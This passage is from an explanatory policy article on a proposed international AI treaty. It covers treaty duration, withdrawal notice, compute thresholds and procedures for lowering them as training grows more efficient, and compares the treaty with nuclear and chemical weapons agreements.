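The MIRI draft has no end date because its sponsors think making advanced AI safe could take decades. Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, the new organisation would propose conditions for raising the computing limit. These would cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

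Governments can accept a fixed term more easily when they are unsure about the dangers and benefits. The deadline also forces them to decide, which gives states that want concessions some bargaining power, as NPT parties found in 1995. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the treaty to lapse would use its last years to prepare for a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal. His proposal also favours a party that wants the limits to end, because that party can refuse every set of conditions and then refuse the extension.

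Indefinite duration removes that risk, but it may keep burdensome restrictions in force after they are no longer needed. Finke examined the termination clauses of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its goal. Automatic renewal, which NPT parties considered in 1995, would let the parties to an AI treaty regularly decide whether its restrictions are still needed, without letting any one party force the treaty to expire.

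The choice of duration also depends on how easily individual states can leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the shortest time it has taken so far to build a large AI data centre. He reasons that members need time to respond before a country outside the treaty can catch up with them. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Other states could still attack its AI facilities if it later pursued superintelligence.

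Twelve months gives the remaining parties more time to prepare, though task lengths would grow eightfold in that time if they doubled every four months. The harsher exit terms would deter smaller countries from withdrawing. It is much harder to imagine the United States or China dismantling its data centres because it had left a treaty, or ratifying one that required this.

### A worked example: when training becomes more efficient

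Suppose governments adopt MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations because they consider models trained with less computation safe enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁴ operations at the start would need about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 3.7 × 10²² after three and 4.1 × 10²¹ after five.

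The draft requires developers to report only training runs above 10²² operations. If the thresholds stayed the same, after a little over four years a developer could therefore train a model as capable as those originally banned without reporting it. The draft restricts research on more efficient training partly to prevent this, so efficiency would improve more slowly if the restrictions worked.

Suppose that in the seventh month of the treaty, inspectors discover a training method that cuts the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, as the transformer reportedly did. To restore the original protection, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. Whether they succeeded would depend on their procedure for changing the limit.

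| Procedure | What would happen | When the lower limit could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment on the NPT model | A conference votes, then governments ratify | Probably years later, and only for states that ratify |
| Review conference every five years, by consensus | Delegates wait 53 months, and any party can block the change | Month 60, as a political commitment |
| Yearly meeting with power to change the number | Delegates wait five months and then vote | Month 12 |
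| Procedure for the chemical schedules | The change takes effect after about a year if nobody objects, or goes to a vote | Month 19, or about month 27 if it took as long as the Novichok listing |
| Procedure in the EU's AI Act | Legislators have three to six months to object | Month 10 to 13, plus time for consultation |
| MIRI's draft | The Director-General acts at once, but the United States and China must both confirm the change | Month 7, lapsing in month 8 if either refuses |
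| Automatic threefold cut every year | Nobody has to decide anything | Month 24, when the second cut takes effect |

The ordinary review conference performs worst, partly because it is slow. Parties also cannot interpret a limit of 10²⁴ to mean a smaller number, so without an amendment they could at most promise to stay below the written limit.

Automatic cuts suit steady progress better than a sudden jump. If progress slowed, they could also become too strict and eventually restrict ordinary computers needlessly. Emergency powers work best for a jump, but they need a quick way to make the change permanent. A treaty could combine the two by keeping an emergency reduction in force until the parties voted on it, rather than letting it lapse after 30 days.

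Any delay could have lasting effects, because developers might use the new method to train powerful models in the meantime. If they published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, inspectors could not recover every copy. Scher and colleagues accept this problem for models released before their treaty takes effect. They would let people keep using those models but limit further training.

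### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Villalobos and Maas criticise proposals that rely on loose analogies with existing treaties, because such analogies can lead governments to copy unsuitable institutions. Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show an arrangement is possible but don't show that it will work for AI.

The main difference is that governments control nuclear warheads, while private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI treaty would limit. A lower threshold could make an expensive data centre much less valuable, so its owner would have reason to lobby against the change or challenge it in court. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over chips through eminent domain, its power to force the sale of private property, but it would have to pay compensation. Updating a list of nerve agents costs industry very little by comparison.

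AI also has far more civilian value than any weapon. Nuclear and biological technology have peaceful uses too, but inspectors can often tell a power station from a warhead. The same AI model might help a doctor, a programmer and someone planning an attack. Lowering a computing limit would therefore always affect harmless work, and the pressure to loosen the rules would grow as AI became more useful.

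Computation is only a rough measure of danger. Scholefield and colleagues treat it as an "initial filter" for models that need closer examination, since the link between computation and capability is an observed trend that may not continue. Developers can also improve some systems by letting them use more computation when they answer a question, and a limit on training computation does not cover this use.

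AI is easier to control than biology in one respect, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could count and monitor the chips much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium, whereas a biological weapons programme may need only common laboratory equipment. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train dangerous models with a few ordinary computers.

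Lewis doubts governments will reach any such agreement soon. He argues that the nuclear treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a shared fear of war. In August 2026 he saw no comparable consensus about AI and thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss its risks seriously with the United States. He also thought China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress. He would rather ask how to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC.

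Supporters of a treaty accept part of this criticism. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building between the United States and China. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured slower AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. He adds that some people see the lack of an agreed way to relax the limits as an obstacle to any treaty. A credible review clause might therefore persuade some hesitant governments to sign, but it could not create the shared sense of danger that Lewis considers necessary.
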